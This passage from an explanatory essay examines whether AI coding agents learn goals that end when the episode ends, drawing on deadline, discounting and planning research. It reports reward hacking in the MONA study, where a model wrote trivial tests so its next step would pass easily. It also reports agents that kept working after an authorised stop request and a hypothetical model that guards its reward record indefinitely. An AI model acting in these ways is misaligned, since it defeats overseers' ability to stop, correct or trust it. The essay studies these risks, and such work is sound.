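They then tested whether the model takes a deadline into account. In 960 investment prompts, it could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000 to $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. The model still chose the larger payment 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options, and the size of the larger payment made almost no difference.

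In this model, information about time horizons is easy to read and steering can change the choice, but the model doesn't reliably use a stated deadline. The equivalent in a coding agent would be a clear internal representation of "until submission" that had little effect on which edits it made.

The failure is common but not universal. Among 29 other models, leading commercial ones such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an option that met the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. The only others to reach this level were some smaller Claude models, which relied on a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. No published experiment appears to show how the successful models represent the deadline. Their success shows only that they can follow a deadline stated in a prompt, whereas a goal learned in training would have to include its own deadline.

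Preferring sooner rewards is also different from having a time limit. Economists often describe human impatience with

V = r / (1 + kt),

where r is the reward, t is the delay in days and k measures impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a k of about 0.013 for people and values 3 to 8 times lower for language models. With k = 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now, and with k = 0.004 it is worth about $71. In both cases the value shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. A goal that ends at submission would give full weight to what happens before that point and none to anything after it. An impatient agent could still act on the distant future if the stakes were high enough, while an agent with a limited goal would not.

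### When the reward fits both goals

Even if a coding agent can represent both outcomes and act on either, training must still favour the limited one for the agent to learn it as its goal. Suppose that action a gives a probability p(a) that the code works at submission, and that working code then lasts d(a) years. An agent with the limited goal maximises p(a), while one that aims for as many years of working code as possible maximises p(a) × d(a). If every action leads to code that lasts equally long, d(a) is constant and both agents choose the same action. They then receive the same reward, so training does not directly favour either goal.

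The goals come apart only when lasting code costs something at submission. Suppose the agent has time for one more change:

| Change | Works at submission | Lasts if it works | Expected years of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a rare error | 90% | 1 year | 0.9 |
| Replace an outdated library | 60% | 10 years | 6 |

The agent with the limited goal fixes the error. The other agent replaces the library and gets less reward on average, so training pushes it towards fixing the error instead. If there is time for both changes, there is no conflict.

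The frequency of such conflicts in training depends on the tasks. In many tasks, nobody uses the code after the tests have run, so durability has no effect the agent can observe. An agent that understands this might also fix the error in training and replace the library once real users depend on the code. Training could then penalise neither goal, even though the two lead to different behaviour in deployment.

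Experiments do show that the period covered by the reward affects what a coding model learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash first write tests for a programming problem, then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the first step by

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, which made the second step easy. Its reward rose, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

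MONA drops later rewards and trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. This judgement can't depend on what actually happens next. The model then scored lower on the tests it wrote and higher on the hidden ones. It had stopped using the first step to make the next step's reward easy to earn, because that reward no longer affected what it learned about the first step.

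This supports the claim that training can shorten the range over which a model plans for reward. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method only removes an incentive for longer-term aims, which the model could still have acquired elsewhere. Their experiment also had no outcomes after the final step, so it couldn't show whether such outcomes would affect the model's choices.

Qualities that the reward leaves out can also get worse during training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), training on the reward for a whole coding task raised that reward by 0.331, while the average quality score of the individual steps fell by 0.097. A test at submission doesn't measure durability either, so training might reduce it, even in a model that represents it clearly.

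Developers can also design a reward to shape preferences about time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game last longer. Their reward encourages an agent to choose each possible length equally often and to collect as many coins as it can within that length. The agent should then have no tendency to prolong or shorten the game. This method works by including a choice about time in the training task, and ordinary coding tasks have no such choice. However, an agent that is indifferent to the length of a game could still care about what happens after it, so this indifference is not the same as having a goal that ends on time.

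### Where the limit falls

If training does produce a limited goal, its limit may not match the end of the episode. A limit at submission would be relatively easy for a coding agent to learn, because the agent can recognise submission as an event without knowing what time it is. A limit such as "within the next hour" would be much harder to learn. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model receives tokens and has no direct access to elapsed time.

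Experiments suggest that agents also have trouble when someone tells them the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), models negotiated under a deadline. Explicit feedback about time changed the outcomes compared with giving models only the total time available, so they had evidently not kept track of time themselves. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents consider the passage of time when deciding to use a tool. According to *AgentTime* (2026), agents kept failing at this even when they had timestamps.

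An event can also be a poor guide to the end of the episode when the setting changes. In training, submission comes right before the reward and nothing follows it. In deployment, a user may ask for corrections, merge the code and release it a week later. A goal that ended at submission in training might now end at the first draft, at the release or when the user stops asking. Some coding agents already treat finishing the task as more important than the end of the session. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents carried on after verifying an authorised request to stop, citing unfinished work.

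The developers may also misjudge where the episode ends. If they rerun the tests a month later and adjust the old rewards, the episode lasts until then, even if they define it as ending sooner. Carlsmith describes a more extreme case, in which a model's learned goal is that nobody ever edits the reward recorded for its episode. The model would then have a reason to protect that record indefinitely, even though its goal concerns a single episode.

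### Limits that come from planning

Failing to find distinct representations of the two code sentences would not show that a model's goal has no time limit. A model can also behave as if its goal had a time limit because it only plans a short way ahead. A chess program that looks three moves ahead ignores the fourth, even though its goal of winning isn't limited to three moves.

Researchers have found traces of such planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which probes predicted GPT-2's output four tokens ahead and found upcoming moves in the chess network Leela up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. These figures aren't upper limits, because the researchers chose in advance how far ahead to look.

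A model's training is not a reliable guide to its planning either. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that models trained to predict the next token write coherent long texts, even though this training might seem to make them short-sighted. Carlsmith adds that the training also rewards a transformer for computing things at one token that help it predict later ones. Treating each token as an episode would therefore understate how far ahead training encourages the model to look.

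A goal can also have nothing to do with future consequences. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose only goal is to answer honestly, whatever the answer leads to. This goal doesn't extend past the episode, even though it involves no deadline. Similarly, a coding agent that only follows good programming habits might write durable code because those habits produce it, without aiming for the code to last.

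An agent whose goal ends when it submits its code can behave the same as one that aims for code that lasts but plans only as far as submission. Their behavior would differ if they could plan further ahead. If the developers gave both agents a longer memory and a tool for scheduling later work, the second might start renewing certificates and replacing old libraries, while the first would have no reason to.
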